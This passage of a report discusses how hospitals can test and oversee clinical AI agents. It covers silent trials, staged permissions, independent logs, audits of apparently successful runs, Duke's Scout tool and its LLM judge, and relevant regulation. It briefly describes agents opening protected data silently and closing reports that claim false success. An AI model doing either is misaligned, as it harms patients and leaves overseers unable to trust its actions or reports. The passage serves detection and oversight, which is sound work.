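If the agent proposes 1 gram of magnesium and the clinician orders 2, the evening's level shows the effect of 2 grams, so nobody learns whether 1 gram would have been enough. If the agent then has to decide on a second dose, it is responding to a situation that its own order would not have produced. The longer the task, the further the patient's actual course can diverge from the course under the agent's orders.

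Orders that never reach the record also cannot be lost or duplicated, and no pharmacist can object to them. Sending the orders to a copy of the record would expose failed saves and duplicates, but it would not show how a patient would have responded. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running a system alongside existing work in this way, and says that doing so can assess the impact on workflow. The workflow claim seems too optimistic, because staff who never see the output cannot come to rely on it.

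The method suits read-only tasks better, because the agent can actually carry out every step. It also suits LLM judges, whose only output is a verdict. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) suggests testing judges silently on real cases before clinicians see their verdicts.

A silent trial can run long enough to be informative. If a hospital had 20 suitable magnesium cases a day, it would take 15 days to collect the 300 error-free results that put an upper limit of about 1% on the error rate.

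### Widening the agent's permissions

After a silent trial, a hospital can let the agent affect care in stages. Each stage exposes new failures, so each needs its own evidence. The following requirements would be reasonable:

| Permission | Evidence to require first | What could still go unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Tests with planted errors, correct patient matching, a log of every tool call | Facts the agent left out, records it had no need to open |
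| Draft | Silent trial on local patients, measured rate of omissions | Errors in drafts that clinicians sign unread |
| Act with approval | Share of planted errors that clinicians catch in the time they normally have, proof that orders save correctly | Errors in evidence that nobody opens |
| Act within limits | Enough audited orders to bound the error rate, limits that ordinary software enforces | Errors within the limits and outside the audit |

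For the magnesium agent, the limits might be a single dose of up to 2 grams for adults with normal kidney function, with no repeat dose until a new blood magnesium result arrives. Software outside the agent should enforce these limits, because an agent that misreads a rule may also misread a limit.

Read-only access is safer but still carries risks. In *EHR-MCP*, Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) connected a GPT-4.1 agent to the live record database of a Tokyo hospital. The agent retrieved data almost perfectly in simple tasks but had difficulty with complex ones. An agent can also open information it does not need. *Accessed, never disclosed* (2026) describes a test for this that uses canaries, which are marked values planted in protected data. If an agent opens the data but the canary does not appear in its answer, the access is silent. A patient or clinician cannot detect silent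 access from the answer, but it is visible in the tool calls.

Duke University's health system provides the most detailed example of staged release. Its tool, Scout, searches a patient's record in several steps and answers with a citation for each claim. It does not recommend treatment. Users can save instructions for others to reuse, and *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists what Duke requires before an instruction can be shared more widely. About five users may share an instruction after it succeeds in more than 85% of assessments of accuracy, completeness and relevance, on at least five patients. Use by up to about 20 people requires at least 30 evaluated runs. Use across the whole health system requires formal approval and continuing automated checks. By August 2026, users had saved 752 instructions,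 two of which had received formal approval for use across the health system.

These thresholds are too low to rule out rare errors. Even if all 30 runs were correct and reviewers would have noticed any mistake, the upper bound on the error rate would be just under 10%. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the thresholds. They are easier to defend for a search tool with citations than for an agent that orders drugs. Duke's stages also depend on how many people use an instruction, whereas a hospital whose agent takes actions would need to consider how much harm one unreviewed action could do.

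Nolla Health's full review of its first 100 acne patients in Utah has the same problem. Even if the reviewer were perfect and found all 100 prescriptions correct, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would still be 3%.

### Logs and incident reports

A hospital needs to log the full trajectory of any agent that has permission to act. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, argue that many failures appear only in the full trajectory. But a long run can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any one failure, and developers who inspect these logs rarely turn what they look for into automatic tests. The hospital therefore also needs software that compares each claim in the agent's closing report with the tool calls and the record, as in the earlier check for false success.

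The log should also be outside the control of the system it describes. Duke's security review found that Scout's audit logs needed to be independently verifiable, so the developers sent prompts and responses to the university's separate log system. Yeh and colleagues report that such records also let Duke identify which users a defect may have affected. In a hospital where an agent places orders, the same search could find other patients who received a wrong order for the same reason.

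In 2026, Duke found two defects in Scout that could have produced normal-looking answers. In the first, part of Scout could fail after it had started to return evidence. The check for evidence had already run by then, so Scout could in principle have answered without evidence. The developers moved the check to just before the final answer and added two tests that now run before every release. In the second, the model misread descriptions of drug doses and added them up wrongly in drafts of discharge summaries. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how clinicians write about doses could spot the mistake. Duke caught it before clinical use and instructed Scout to copy doses word for word and not to calculate them.

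Incident reports also identify failures that staff or patients notice, but they are a poor measure of how many occur. In Scout's pilot, users rated only 277 of 6,641 responses, or 4.2%. Duke later built error reporting into the application because sorting informal messages became too slow as use grew.

### Scout's automated judge

*A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, by Gao, Balu and colleagues, tested whether an LLM judge could do some of the checking. The pilot ran from September to December 2025 and had 213 users. In a separate trial with 20 participants, staff finished record-search tasks 37.6% faster with Scout, and blinded physicians found the quality no worse.

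The judge, GPT-4.1, assessed 70 outputs from the trial tasks, not the pilot's queries. It split each output into claims and compared them with the patient's chart. It reported 27 hallucinations and 24 inaccuracies, and found neither in 47 of the outputs. Gao and colleagues then checked every claim in five outputs by hand:

| Judge's verdict | Claims | Supported by the chart | Not supported |
|---|---|---|---|
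| Supported | 170 | 170 | 0 |
| Unsupported | 17 | 11 | 6 |

Most of the apparent errors were therefore mistakes by the judge. It sometimes missed evidence that Scout had cited correctly. Two of the six remaining claims were also true but lacked a proper citation. A hospital that reported the judge's raw count would have greatly overstated Scout's errors.

The 170 accepted claims matter more than the false alarms for finding invisible failures. All 170 were correct, which is encouraging, but they came from only five outputs. The method is also not designed to find omissions, and neither are the faithfulness checks on clinical notes.

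### Auditing runs that look successful

To estimate how many failures get past every check, a hospital has to examine a random sample of the runs in which nothing seemed wrong, because flagged runs and complaints are weak evidence about the rest. The auditor needs to see more than the original reviewer did, including the tool calls and the patient's record.

Let N be the number of apparently successful runs, m the number audited, k the number of audited runs with a failure, and r the share of failures that the auditor recognizes. The estimated number of undetected failures is

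N × k / (m × r).

Suppose 10,000 runs pass every check in a month, and an auditor examines 300 of them and finds three failures. If the auditor recognizes every failure, the estimate is 100 undetected failures among the 10,000 runs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 20 to 290. If the auditor recognizes only 80% of failures, the estimate rises to 125. At ten minutes per run, the audit takes 50 hours.

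Such an audit is expensive, but no other method in use directly estimates what the hospital is missing. The hospital can make it more useful by sampling drug orders more heavily than appointment bookings, then weighting the results to match the real mix of tasks. An audit still cannot find a failure that left no trace in any evidence the auditor can obtain, such as an allergy the scribe invented when nobody kept the recording.

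### What regulators require

Existing rules cover parts of this process. In England, two NHS standards require manufacturers (DCB0129) and healthcare organizations (DCB0160) to analyze hazards in health software and log them. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, including many AI medical devices, to record events automatically. It also requires providers to collect and analyze performance data after release, and to design systems so that human overseers can stay aware of automation bias. As of late 2026, the Act's duties did not yet apply to AI in medical devices.

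In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) device rules apply to an agent only if it counts as a medical device. Federal law excludes administrative software and some software whose recommendations clinicians can independently review. A scheduling agent therefore falls outside the rules, while an agent that orders drugs without review would be harder to exclude.

Device makers in the US, the EU and the UK must report serious incidents, but the deadlines run from when the company learns of the incident, so companies don't have to report failures that nobody notices. The EU's requirement to analyze performance data comes closer to covering undetected failures. But none of these rules specifies how many apparently successful runs to audit or requires an estimate of how many failures the checks missed.

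Reporting guidelines for medical AI have a similar gap. Fan and colleagues reviewed them and found that none fully covers matters specific to agents, such as their permissions and records of their actions. For early clinical studies, they recommend publishing logs of the agent's actions, clinicians' overrides, and cases the agent declined or passed to a person.

ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, began a program called ADVOCATE in 2026 to develop an agent for patients with cardiovascular disease and obtain FDA authorization for it. The program also includes a supervisory agent to monitor clinical agents in use. As with any checker, the supervisory agent's value will depend on the evidence it receives and its measured detection rate.

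Nolla Health's monthly 10% spot check in Utah includes runs that appear successful. But if the app issued 300 prescriptions in a month and the physician found no errors in the required 30, the upper bound on wrong prescriptions that month would still be about 28.
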